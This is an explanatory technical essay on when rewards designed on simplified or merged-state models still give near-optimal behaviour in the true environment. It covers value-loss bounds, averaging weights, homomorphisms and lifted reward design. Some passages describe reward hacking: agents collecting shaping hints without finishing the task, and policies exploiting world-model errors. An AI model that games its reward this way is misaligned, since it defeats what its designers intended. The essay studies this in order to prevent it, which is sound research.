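# When a reward designed on a simplified model still gives good behaviour in the true environment

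## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical scores called rewards. Each time the agent takes an action, its situation changes and it receives a reward. Over many rounds, it comes to favour actions that lead to high total reward. Somebody has to choose the rewards. For a floor-cleaning robot, the reward might be one point per square metre of clean floor, minus a penalty for every chair leg it hits.

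People usually design a reward on a simplified version of the environment, such as a floor plan with a few dozen regions, a physics simulator, or a handful of test rooms. They check that the agent behaves well there, then use the result in the true environment. Whether the agent still behaves well after the move is partly a mathematical question, since some theorems guarantee it under stated conditions, and partly an empirical one.

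### Decision processes, policies and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) illustrates an MDP with a small grid from a standard textbook, which has eleven open cells and four moves. Entering one corner cell gives a reward of 1, entering the cell below it gives −1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.99.

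A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its value from a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The Q-value is the same sum with the first action fixed in advance:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The Q-value of an action in a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states s′. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value. A finite MDP has at least one policy that is best from every state, so we can speak of "the best policy" even when several tie.

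If no single reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon and is roughly how many steps ahead matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9, 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A reward's weight falls gradually with delay, so at γ = 0.95 a reward twenty steps away still counts for about 36% of its undiscounted amount. The effective horizon appears in nearly every guarantee on this subject because small losses add up over repeated steps. A policy that loses 0.01 at each step loses 0.2 in value at γ = 0.95 and 1 at γ = 0.99.

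### Merging states and lifting the result

The best-studied way to simplify an MDP is to treat many states as one. An abstraction map sends each true state to an abstract state, and the set of true states that share an abstract state is called a block. Abel's example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect which way it should walk, so the map can keep only the distance along the hall, which reduces a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states, one per row.

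A smaller MDP needs one reward and one set of transition probabilities for each block and action. Both are usually computed as weighted averages over the true states in the block, with weights that sum to one. The block's reward for an action is the weighted average of its members' rewards. Its probability of moving to a target block is the weighted average, with the same weights, of each member's total probability of landing in that block. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, place no other restriction on the weights. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, makes them equal, which is convenient but assumes something about where the agent will spend its time.

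Lifting maps a solution of the small MDP back to the true states. Lifting a policy means giving each true state the action that the policy assigns to its block. Devidze lifts rewards in the same way, giving every state in a block the block's reward.

Lifting causes no loss when the map is exact. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) call a map exact only when the states it merges have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each block. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) relies on this for agents that receive their observations late. An optimal policy for the exact small model stays optimal after lifting, while an approximate model comes with a bound on the loss. The first question for the theory is how large such losses get when the merged states are only similar.

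### The question, stated exactly

Suppose a designer writes a designed reward for a simplified model. The true environment has its own states and transitions, and the true reward expresses what the designer wants there. Take the policy that is best for the designed reward. Run it in the true environment. Score it with the true reward, and compare that score with the best score any policy could have reached:

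value loss = V\*(s) − V^π(s)

Here π is the policy in use, V\* is the value of the best policy, and both terms use the true reward in the true environment. The formula does not include π's score in the simplified model under the designed reward, although that score is often the only number the designer has seen.

A designer can carry a finished policy from the simplified model to the true environment, in which case errors in the model and errors in the reward both contribute to the loss. Alternatively, the designer can carry over only the reward and let the agent work out a new policy in the true environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this second route with an agent that knows the true environment completely. The agent picks the policy that maximises an imperfect reward there, and the true reward then determines its score.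 Any loss in that set-up therefore comes from the imperfect reward alone.

One possible requirement is that the designed and true rewards agree on which policies are optimal. Devidze distinguishes two forms of this invariance. In the strong form, the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies. In the weak form, every policy that is optimal for the designed reward is also optimal for the true one, but some truly optimal policies may not be optimal for the designed reward. The weak form is enough to bring the value loss to zero, because the agent needs only one optimal policy.

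A second answer is that the behaviour need only be near-optimal, meaning that its value loss stays below some tolerance ε from every starting state. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman prove theorems of this kind, and near-optimality is generally the strongest guarantee possible when states are similar but not identical.

The third demand, which is much stricter, is that the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable when such a pair exists. Their cleaning robot example shows how far this demand is from the other two. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, and the designer simplifies this to 1 for each room. The designed reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), but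 the true reward ranks them the other way (2.5 points against 3), so the two rewards are hackable. Yet the best policy under either reward is to clean all three rooms, and the value loss is zero.

Conversely, a designed reward can be unhackable without guaranteeing near-optimal behaviour. If all three rooms are truly worth 1 but the designer leaves out the kitchen, the designed rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The true and designed rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders, so they are unhackable. Yet a robot that cleans only the other two rooms earns the maximum designed reward and misses a third of the true total. Skalse and colleagues note that neither near-optimality nor unhackability implies the other.

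The ranking requirement is stricter when behaviour can be random. With true values of 1, 1.5 and 2 and designed values of 1 each, the two rewards never rank two fixed cleaning plans in opposite orders. But suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another cleans only the kitchen, nine times in ten. The designed reward gives them 1 and 0.9, while the true reward gives them 1 and 1.8, so the ranking reverses. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two rewards that both distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically.

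That rules out almost any simplification, including harmless ones, which is a good reason to use value loss as the main measure. But value loss as defined above assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. In practice, training often stops at a mediocre policy, and then how the reward ranks mediocre policies matters a good deal. Skalse and colleagues chose their strict definition partly for this reason.

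### Three kinds of simplified model

One kind of simplified model merges states into blocks. Its typical fault is that it can be right on average over a block but wrong about every state in it.

Another kind of simplified model keeps the states but only approximates the transitions. Examples include simulators and learned world models (programs trained to predict what an action will lead to). An agent searching for high reward in such a model may settle on behaviour that works only because of a prediction error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the ranking test to this case. It defines two transition models as exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, some pair of policies is ranked in one order under the first model and in the opposite order under the second. The paper argues that safety in a world model concerns the order of all policies, whereas the classical results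 bound only the size of the error. The ranking requirement is hard to meet here too, and the paper proposes a relaxed version with a tolerance.

The third kind samples too few situations, though it may contain no errors. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on terrain with grass and dirt, where it works. Then the robot meets lava. Alice never thought of lava, her terrain classifier produces a meaningless reading for it, and the robot may drive straight in. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests, so she could not have used them to tell which of the two rewards she had written. The paper proposes inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about what the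 designer meant.

Real projects mix the three kinds of simplification. A team might train in a simulator, with coarse states, on a dozen layouts. It still helps to distinguish them because they need different fixes. A more detailed floor plan doesn't help with lava that was missing from the training layouts, and adding test rooms doesn't correct a simulator's friction.

### Where the question arose

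The oldest strand is planning. In Abel's account, Fox, Whitt, Axsäter, and Bertsekas and Castanon grouped states to make dynamic programming computationally feasible. Dynamic programming computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. These researchers took the reward as given and worried only about how much value they lost by grouping states.

Reward shaping introduced a designer who adds intermediate rewards as hints, because an agent rewarded only at the goal can wander for a very long time before it learns anything. Agents learned to collect some of these hints instead of finishing the task. Devidze traces the principled answer to Ng and colleagues, who in 1999 found a kind of hint, called potential-based shaping, that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

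Later work dropped the assumption that the designer's reward is correct. In 2010 Singh and colleagues formalised the choice of a reward for an agent with limited abilities, and observed that the best reward for such an agent may differ from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the designer, rather than the agent, as limited.

### A worked example: the wet floor

Suppose a floor plan lumps ten corridor tiles, nine dry and one wet, into a single block. On each tile a robot can go fast or slow. Fast earns 1 on a dry tile and −5 on the wet one, where the robot skids. Slow earns 0.3 everywhere. With the tiles weighted equally, fast averages (9 × 1 − 5)/10 = 0.4 over the block, which beats 0.3. So the best policy in the simplified model is to go fast, and lifting it makes the robot go fast on all ten tiles.

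But the robot may not cross the ten tiles equally often. If a fraction p of its visits fall on the wet tile, going fast earns (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p per step, which is less than the 0.3 for going slow once p exceeds 0.7/6, or about 0.117. Weighting the tiles equally assumes that p is 0.1, so the designer's conclusion fails if the true value is more than about 1.7 percentage points higher. A policy that can tell the tiles apart would go fast on the dry ones and slow on the wet one, earning 1 − 0.7p per step.

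| Share of visits on the wet tile | Always fast | Always slow | Slow only on the wet tile | Loss per step from always going fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 0.117 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

In the first row the weights are right, but the robot still loses 0.53 per step because it has to use one speed for a block of different tiles. Wrong weights add to this loss. At p = 0.2, the best single speed for the block is slow, which loses 0.56 against the tile-by-tile policy. Going fast loses 1.06, so the wrong guess about p accounts for the other 0.5. If p stays at 0.2 at every step, the loss of 1.06 per step adds up to a value loss of about 21 over an effective horizon of 20.

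Transferring the reward instead of the policy does not fix the design. The lifted reward gives 0.4 for going fast on every tile, including the wet one. Even if the robot had a perfect moisture sensor and learned afresh in the real corridor, it would still speed across the water, because that is the better action under its reward.

The payoffs of 1, −5 and 0.3 are known, but p is not. Kandemir and Çelikok make the same point more generally, noting that the agent doesn't know the weights within a block, so it can't know the block's average reward even if it knows the reward of every state. The value of p may also depend on the robot's behaviour, since a robot that hurries may take a different route from one that does not. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for this by weighting the reward and transition errors according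 to the states visited by two policies, the truly optimal one and the one that is optimal in the abstract model. Under this weighting, a wet tile in an unused corner matters very little, but the same tile in front of the only door can outweigh the benefit of the simplification.

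## How much is lost by merging states that are only alike

The robot lost value in the wet-floor example because one block held tiles with different best speeds. Merging only states that have the same best action is not enough to prevent such losses, and the reason also explains the form of the later bounds.

### Merging without loss

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the known methods of exact merging into five classes, according to what the states in a block must have in common. From strictest to loosest, the states must share:

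- the reward of every action, and its probabilities of leading into each block
- the Q-values of every action under every policy
- the Q-values of every action under the optimal policy
- the best action and its Q-value
- the best action only

Each condition implies the one below it, so the looser conditions allow larger blocks. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the main theorem, that the best policy of the merged MDP is still optimal after lifting under every condition except the last. The last condition requires only that merged states share the best action, and under it the lifted policy may be suboptimal.

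The proof for "best action and its Q-value" starts with a block whose states all have the same best action, with the same Q-value v. The merged MDP averages over the block, so that action's Q-value is still v. Any other action is worth at most v in every state of the block, so its average is also at most v. Planning therefore picks the shared action and gives the block its correct value, so the blocks leading into it also get correct values.

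If the states share only the best action, there is no common v, and the argument fails. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example with four states, two actions and no discounting. From either of two starting states, action A earns 0 and leads to a good state, while action B earns 1 and leads to a poor one. In the good state both actions earn 3 and end the episode. In the poor state A earns 0 and B earns 1. Taking A and then B earns 3, the highest possible total. A is best in both starting states and B is a best action in both of the others, so the rule permits merging each pair into one block.

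After the merger, A and B lead to the same block, but B earns 1 more on the way. The optimal policy in the merged MDP is therefore to take B twice, which earns only 2 in the true environment. Changing the averaging weights does not help, because B is better whatever the block is worth.

The optimal policy, "A in the first block, B in the second", is still a valid policy over blocks, but planning in the merged MDP doesn't find it. This explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Abel lists a loss of zero for merging by best action, which is right in the sense that a good policy over the blocks exists. A designer who solves the merged model and uses the answer also needs planning to find that policy. Jong and Stone's own remedy is to apply such a merger only inside an option, a temporary routine that the agent may start or ignore like any other action. Where the merger is unsafe, the agent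 can learn not to start the routine.

Merging states disrupts learning more easily than planning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates Q-value estimates from experience, converges to an optimal policy if merged states share all their optimal Q-values. If they share only the best action and its value, Walsh and colleagues report that the estimates may never converge unless the agent's behaviour is fixed during learning, although the policy they imply is still optimal.

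Looser conditions for merging can greatly reduce the number of states. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose states also record a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the colour grows with its current value. Merging states by their optimal Q-values removes the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the Q-value of an action the agent should never take. Merging by the best action and its value removes both, so the number of merged states no longer grows with d. Merging by the best action alone also removes one of the two position coordinates, but planning with the resulting states gives a suboptimal policy.

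All of these conditions require exact equality, which is rare in real environments. Abel and colleagues generated a random MDP with 100 states and found no two with identical optimal Q-values, so exact merging by Q-values removed none of them.

### From similar Q-values to a bound on the loss

Suppose instead that, for every action, the optimal Q-values of any two states in a block differ by at most ε, and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let Q be the optimal Q-values in the true environment, Q̄ those in the merged MDP, and φ(s) the block containing s. Abel and colleagues bound the value loss in three steps.

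They begin by comparing the two sets of Q-values. Imagine a process that follows the merged MDP for a number of steps and the true one from then on. With one merged step, a block's Q-value is a weighted average of its members' true Q-values, so it lies within ε of each of them. Each extra merged step adds a new averaging error of at most ε and multiplies the error already present by γ. The total approaches ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which gives

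|Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ ε/(1−γ)

Next comes a single decision. Let a\* be the truly best action in s, and ā the action with the highest Q-value in the merged MDP. At worst, Q̄ is too low for a\* by ε/(1−γ) and too high for ā by the same amount. Since ā still came out on top, its true Q-value can fall short of the best by no more than the sum of the two errors:

V\*(s) − Q(s, ā) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

This is the cost of one poor choice followed by perfect play. The lifted policy may make an equally poor choice at every step, so the final step adds up the discounted costs:

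V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)²

Only the comparison of Q-values used the fact that states were merged. The rest of the argument holds for any agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. If the estimates are wrong by at most δ, the loss is at most 2δ/(1−γ). *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) uses a similar result and cites Singh and Yee (1994) for the proof. In that version, the agent has approximate values for states and looks one step ahead using the true rewards and transitions. If the state values are wrong by at most δ, the loss is at most 2γδ/(1−γ). The extra γ appears because the errors enter only through the value of the next state, which is discounted by γ.

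At γ = 0.95, the three steps give 20ε, 40ε and 800ε. No policy can be worth more than 20, so the 800ε bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. For general γ, this threshold is ε = (1−γ)/2.

| γ | Largest possible value | Bound on the loss | Empty from ε = | That ε as a share of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 200ε | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 800ε | 0.025 | 0.125% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | 0.005 | 0.005% |

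To guarantee a loss of at most 1 at γ = 0.95, a designer would have to know that merged states agree on every Q-value to within 0.00125, which is a demanding tolerance when Q-values can be as large as 20.

Abel and colleagues also analyse merging states by the relative sizes of their Q-values. These can be similar even when the states' values are very different, but the proofs also assume that the sums used to compute the relative sizes are close, which rules out most such merges. Both variants reduce to the main bound with a larger ε.

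### Similar rewards and transitions

Applying the main bound requires the optimal Q-values, but knowing those already solves the problem. Rewards and transition probabilities are easier to inspect. Suppose that, for every action, two merged states' rewards differ by at most ε, and so do their probabilities of moving into any given block. How far apart can their Q-values be?

The rewards contribute at most ε. Each block can then contribute up to γε times the largest possible value. Because the condition limits the gap for each block separately, and not the total, many small gaps can add up. Two states might differ by only 0.01 in their probability of reaching each of a hundred blocks and still lead to quite different places. That is where the number of states enters. Abel and colleagues put the resulting Q-value gap into the main bound and obtain

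value loss ≤ (2ε + 2γε(N − 1))/(1−γ)³

where N is the number of true states. The proof contained a mistake. Abel reports in his thesis that Taïga and colleagues caught it and tightened the result, which now has (1−γ)² in the denominator and the number of blocks in place of N. For 1,000 states in 10 blocks at γ = 0.95, the bound falls from about 15 million times ε to 7,640ε. It is still empty from ε = 0.0026.

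The count disappears altogether if the transition error is a total over all blocks. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take this approach. Let ε_R be the largest reward error and ε_T the largest transition error, both measured between a state and the average of its block, with ε_T as total variation distance. Leaving aside a term for limited data, their bound is

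value loss ≤ 2/(1−γ)² × (ε_R + γε_T/(1−γ))

At γ = 0.95, this bound is 800ε_R + 15,200ε_T. Jiang and colleagues report that Paduraru and colleagues proved a bound smaller by a factor of 1/(1−γ) when data are plentiful. At the same γ, the smaller bound would be 40ε_R + 760ε_T.

The smaller figure for rewards is easy to check. If every reward is wrong by at most ε_R, a comparison of two policies can be off by at most 2ε_R per step, or 40ε_R over an effective horizon of 20. The figure derived through Q-values is twenty times larger because it allows for the worst possible Q-value error at every decision, which errors in the rewards alone cannot produce. (The direct comparison of two models is the simulation lemma, covered in the discussion of mispredicted consequences.) A designer who can bound the errors in the rewards and transitions therefore gets a much better guarantee than one who knows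 only that the Q-values are close. It is more important to check the transitions, because an error of 0.01 in the rewards can reduce the return by at most 0.4, while the same error in the transitions may reduce it by 7.6.

### Five test problems

Abel and colleagues compared the main bound with results on five small problems, all at γ = 0.95. They solved each problem first, then merged states whose optimal Q-values were within ε, with equal weights inside each block. The result depends on the order in which the program considers states, so they repeated the merging with random orders.

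| Problem | Set-up | Trials per setting | States saved | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NChain | Ten states in a row; reaching the end pays 1, going back to the start pays 0.2; actions misfire 20% of the time | 20 | More as ε rises | All |
| Upworld | 10 × 4 grid with reward only along the top | 20 | 30 of 40, even at ε = 0 | All at ε = 0 |
| Minefield | 10 × 4 grid with five mines; 1 for moving up in the top row, 0 for a mine, 0.2 otherwise | 20 | More as ε rises | Very nearly all |
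| Taxi | A taxi collects passengers and delivers them | 200 | Few until ε is about 0.02, then many | All at first, then a sharp drop |
| Random MDP | 100 states, three actions, each leading to one of two random states | 200 | None at ε = 0, then steadily more | Falls steadily |

Upworld has the same structure as the hallway with its exit at the far end, so each row becomes one block, no matter how wide the grid is.

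Taxi shows how pessimistic the bound can be. At ε = 0.02 the bound allows a loss of 16 out of 20, but no value was lost. The value then collapsed as ε increased. The paper puts the start of the fall at 0.02 in one passage but describes the value as fully intact until 0.025 in another, so the collapse begins somewhere in that range. The theorem does not predict a sudden drop. Its bound grows linearly with ε, and by 0.025 it is too weak to rule out any outcome.

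Abel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the taxi problem's goal. The taxi earns its reward by completing deliveries, so it earns nothing once a merger hides a fact it needs to complete them. For instance, a block might combine states with the passenger at different corners of the map, so that no single action suits them all. In the random MDP, many different policies are nearly optimal, so when a merger rules out one, others remain. This explanation fits the results, though the experiments didn't test it separately. It suggests that ε alone doesn't predict the loss well, since two problems with the same ε can have very different losses depending on whether the reward comes in small amounts throughout or only at the end of a long chain of correct actions.

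Solving a problem in order to simplify it makes sense in an experiment, but it defeats the purpose in practice. Merging states by similarity within ε is also hard to compute, because state 1 may resemble state 2, and state 2 resemble state 3, while states 1 and 3 are too far apart to merge. Finding the fewest possible blocks under such a rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for the general case. Abel's thesis avoids this problem by dividing the range of Q-values into intervals of width d and merging states whose Q-values fall into the same intervals for every action. The loss is then at most 2d/(1−γ)², the same as before with d in place of ε. However, this method can produce more blocks, by a factor of up to 2 to the power of the number of actions. For Taxi, which has six actions, that factor is at most 64.

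### Why the averaging weights matter

The main bound holds for any weights within a block, but Van Roy shows that the choice of weights can matter a great deal. His agent stores one value per block and chooses actions by looking one step ahead with the true rewards and transitions. His worst case is easiest to follow in costs, so lower numbers are better.

One example has a large number of states, with the odd-numbered ones in one block and the even-numbered ones in another. In state 1, the agent stays put at a cost of 0. Every other odd state has a cost of 1 and leads to state 1. Every even state except state 2 has a cost of −1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, the agent can either move to state 1 at a cost of 0 or stay at a positive cost, so it should move. The optimal total costs are therefore 0 or 1 in the odd block and 0 or −1 in the even block, so they differ by at most 1 within each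 block.

When all the states are weighted equally, the odd block in the merged model costs 1 at every step forever, because nearly every odd state costs 1 and leads to another odd state. At γ = 0.95 this totals 20. The even block likewise refunds 1 at every step, for a total of −20. From state 2, moving appears to lead to a cost of 20 and staying to a refund of 20. The discounted difference is 0.95 × 40 = 38, so the agent stays for any fee below 38. It pays that fee at every step, and the loss approaches 38 × 20 = 760.

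That is exactly the largest loss Van Roy's bound allows for states that differ by 1, so the bound cannot be improved for equal weights. If we rescale the example's rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the states in a block differ by about 0.026 and the agent loses 19.5 of a possible 20. The threshold of 0.025 in the table above therefore reflects losses that can actually occur, not just a loose proof.

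With a small change, the example applies to lifted policies, which must use one action per block. The agent now chooses in a separate, unmerged state whether to move to state 1 for free or pay the fee to enter state 2, and state 2 leads back to this separate state. The agent pays the fee every second step and loses about 390. Abel and colleagues' bound on the loss is 800 here, so it is at most about twice as large as necessary.

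Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it removes the problem. In Van Roy's full version, the agent occasionally jumps to a random state but spends almost all of its time in states 1 and 2, so those two states dominate their blocks. Both blocks then get a value close to 0, and the agent leaves state 2, as it should. With these weights, the loss averaged over the states the agent visits is at most γ/(1−γ) times the difference within a block, which gives a bound of 19 in this example instead of 760. The 19 is a bound on the average loss and the 760 on the maximum, but Van Roy shows that the two measures of loss agree as γ approaches 1, so the improvement is real for long horizons.

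The right weights depend on the policy, which depends on the block values, which in turn depend on the weights. A consistent combination of the three may not exist. Adding some random exploration to the agent's behaviour guarantees that one does, but no known algorithm is certain to find it. Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* offers a partial solution. TD(0), a standard learning method, updates the value of each state as the agent passes through it, so it automatically weights states by how often the agent visits them. If it converges, the better bound holds.

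Equal weights are therefore a risky default for someone building a merged model by hand. It is safer to solve the model, run the resulting policy in the true environment or a good simulator, count how often it visits each original state, and check whether the recommended actions change when those counts set the weights. This is a heuristic and may cycle without settling on a policy, but it would catch a mistake like the one in the wet-floor example.

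### Matching actions as well as states

So far, merged states have had to respond alike to the same action. Researchers call two states bisimilar, a term from the study of computing processes, if they meet the strictest of the five conditions for exact merging. Bisimulation misses the likeness between states that respond alike to different actions. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, use a cross-shaped map with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. Going south from the tip of the northern arm is equivalent to going north from the tip of the southern one, but no two cells on the map are bisimilar.

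An MDP homomorphism allows for this. It maps states to blocks and, separately for each state, maps that state's actions to the block's actions. The merged model of the cross needs only an action "towards the centre", which corresponds to south in the northern arm and west in the eastern one. Lifting a policy means translating the action it chooses for a block into a corresponding action in the current state.

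Exact homomorphisms are as brittle as exact bisimulation, since a tiny change in one probability can break the match. Taylor and colleagues therefore define a distance between states. For a pair of actions, one in each state, it adds the difference in reward, multiplied by a constant c, to the difference in where the actions lead. The second difference is how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of outcomes into the other. How far depends on the same distance between states, so the program repeats the calculation until the values settle. Taylor and colleagues compare each action with the closest action available in the other state, whereas earlier distances compared it only with the same action, so their distance is never larger than the earlier one.

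Taylor and colleagues tested both distances on the cross, with moves that succeed 80% of the time. The flexible distance reduced the 25 cells to about 6 or 7 blocks, close to the natural seven, with one block for the centre and one for the cells at each of the six distances from it. The strict distance tended to merge neighbouring cells first, and neighbours can behave quite differently. To make the comparison fair, they halved the tolerance for the flexible distance, because its guarantee is twice as loose as the strict one's at the same tolerance.

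The guarantee is no stronger than the others. If every state lies within ε of its block's representative, a state's optimal value differs from its block's by at most 4ε/(c(1−γ)). The proof requires c ≤ 1−γ, so at γ = 0.95 the bound is at least 1,600ε. Matching actions reduces the number of states by recognising symmetry, but the bound still grows steeply with the effective horizon. The distance can also take a lot of computation. Taylor and colleagues suggest it for cases where the later benefit justifies a large computation in advance, such as software for mobile devices.

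The idea of solving a smaller problem with its own states and actions goes back to Whitt in the 1970s. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the near-optimality guarantees to environments that are not MDPs.

### How coarse to go

If merging can only lose information, why not keep every distinction? One reason is the cost of planning. Another is data. A model with many states needs many observations to estimate, and with few observations a crude but well-estimated model may lead to better behaviour than a detailed one full of noise. Jiang and colleagues put both effects into one bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

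value loss ≤ 2/(1−γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error)

The approximation error is the combination of ε_R and ε_T given earlier, which comes from merging unlike states. The estimation error is

1/(1−γ) × √( ln(2KA/δ) / 2n )

where K is the number of blocks, A the number of actions, and n the smallest number of observations for any action in any block.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and four actions, and a coarse map groups the states into 10 blocks. If 40,000 observations are spread evenly, the coarse map has 1,000 for each action in each block, while the full state space has only 10 for each action in each state. At γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the estimation error is about 1.2 for the coarse map and 15.5 for the full state space. By this measure the coarse map is better unless merging adds more than 14.3 to the approximation error, which can't exceed 20. With a hundred times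 as much data, both estimation errors shrink tenfold, and the coarse map is better only if merging adds less than 1.4.

These numbers are useful for comparison but not as guarantees, because the bound multiplies them by 800 and the largest possible value is 20. Even for a perfect map with 10 blocks, the bound becomes informative only after about 2.4 million observations of each action in each block.

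The approximation error is usually unknown, so Jiang and colleagues propose a test for choosing between a coarse map and a finer one that subdivides its blocks. The test estimates the coarse model from the data, computes its Q-values, and then updates them once using the averages from the finer blocks. If the coarse map loses nothing important, the values should barely change. The test chooses the finer map if some value changes by at least twice that map's estimation error, and otherwise keeps the coarse one. They prove that the result is as good as knowing in advance which map has the smaller bound, up to a factor that is proportional to the effective horizon and can reach 41 at γ = 0.95. The method extends to a series of maps, each finer than the last.

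The test also works when neither map is exact, as is usual, but it needs observations from the true environment recorded in enough detail to tell the finer blocks apart. For example, a designer who never recorded whether the floor was wet cannot use the test to discover that wet and dry tiles belong in different blocks.

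## Designing a reward on merged states and using it in the full environment

The bounds on merged states apply when a designer solves the merged model and lifts its policy. But many agents have to learn their own policies. They may see more detail than the model contains, or represent states with a neural network, so the designer can steer them only through the reward. A merged model is small enough for the designer to work out helpful intermediate rewards, which the agent can use in the true environment.

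In 2021, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They assume a teacher who knows the true reward and its best policies, and who writes a new reward for a learner. The new reward should speed up learning, and any policy that is optimal for it should also be optimal for the true reward. It should also be zero in most states, so that people can read and check it. The basic method works directly on small environments. For large ones, the teacher merges states first.

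### From the true environment to the merged model and back

The version for large environments has four steps:

1. Average the true environment into a merged MDP, with equal weights inside each block, and find the optimal policies of that MDP.
2. Design a new reward for the merged MDP that keeps those policies optimal.
3. Lift the new reward to the true states.
4. Let the agent learn from the lifted reward in the true environment.

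Lifting a reward carries a risk that lifting a policy does not. The teacher chose the reward to make certain actions best under the merged model's transitions, but the agent will learn which actions are best under the true transitions, which may not be the actions the teacher intended.

The design step has to satisfy two constraints. Take an optimal policy π of the merged model that the teacher wants to preserve. A candidate reward R̂ gives it Q-values through the Bellman equation,

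Q^π(x, a) = R̂(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) Q^π(x′, π(x′))

and these must satisfy

Q^π(x, π(x)) ≥ Q^π(x, a) + gap(x)

for every block x and every wrong action a, meaning one that is not optimal in x under the original reward. Here gap(x) is the action gap in x under the original reward. The preserved policy must therefore beat every wrong action by at least the margin that separated the best action from its nearest rival before. Without a required margin, the design software could return a reward under which the right action is better by only 0.000001. A tiny difference between the merged and true transitions could then reverse the agent's choice.

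Both constraints are linear in R̂, so standard optimisation software can search for the most informative reward that meets them. Devidze and colleagues measure informativeness by comparing right and wrong actions over short horizons, such as the next 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. A reward scores well if the right action is ahead by the full gap even when the agent counts only the next few rewards. To keep the reward sparse, a greedy procedure adds states one at a time, up to a set limit, each time picking the state that improves the score most.

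The theory preserves every optimal policy of the merged model, while the experiments preserved only one to reduce the number of constraints. Preserving only one is risky when actions tie, because the margin constraint as written compares the preserved policy only with wrong actions. Suppose that in block s an agent can finish for a reward of 1, or move to block u for 0.1 and finish there for 1. At γ = 0.9 both routes are worth 1. Going back from u to s is wrong because it is worth only 0.9. If the teacher preserves only the policy that finishes at once, the constraints allow a designed reward of 100 for moving from s to u, and the agent will move back and forth between the two blocks forever. Preserving both optimal policies rules this reward out, because under the policy that moves from s to u, going back to s would be worth far more than finishing.

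### The guarantee and its proof

The 2021 paper's main text gives the guarantee in words, and Devidze's thesis states it as a theorem with two conditions. One condition, like those for lifted policies, requires merged states to be similar. For each action, their rewards may differ by at most ε_R, and the absolute differences in their probabilities of moving into each block may add up to at most ε_T. This sum ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation distance. All the transition figures below use it.

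The other condition, which we can call the spreading condition, involves an imaginary environment with the true states but different transitions. An action takes the agent into each block with the merged model's probability, and the agent then lands on any of that block's states with equal chance. For every state and action, the summed difference between these spread-out transitions and the true ones must be at most

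(1−γ)² g / (2γR_max)

where g is the smallest action gap in the merged model and R_max is the largest reward. If both conditions hold, the theorem bounds the loss of every policy that is optimal for the lifted reward in the true environment:

value loss ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ)² + γε_T R_max/(2(1−γ)³)

The proof first compares the true environment with the merged one under the original reward. A result of Abel and colleagues bounds the difference between their Q-values by ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T R_max/(2(1−γ)²). A result of Singh and Yee implies that acting on the merged Q-values loses at most 2/(1−γ) times that amount, which bounds the loss of the merged model's optimal policies when they are lifted to the true environment.

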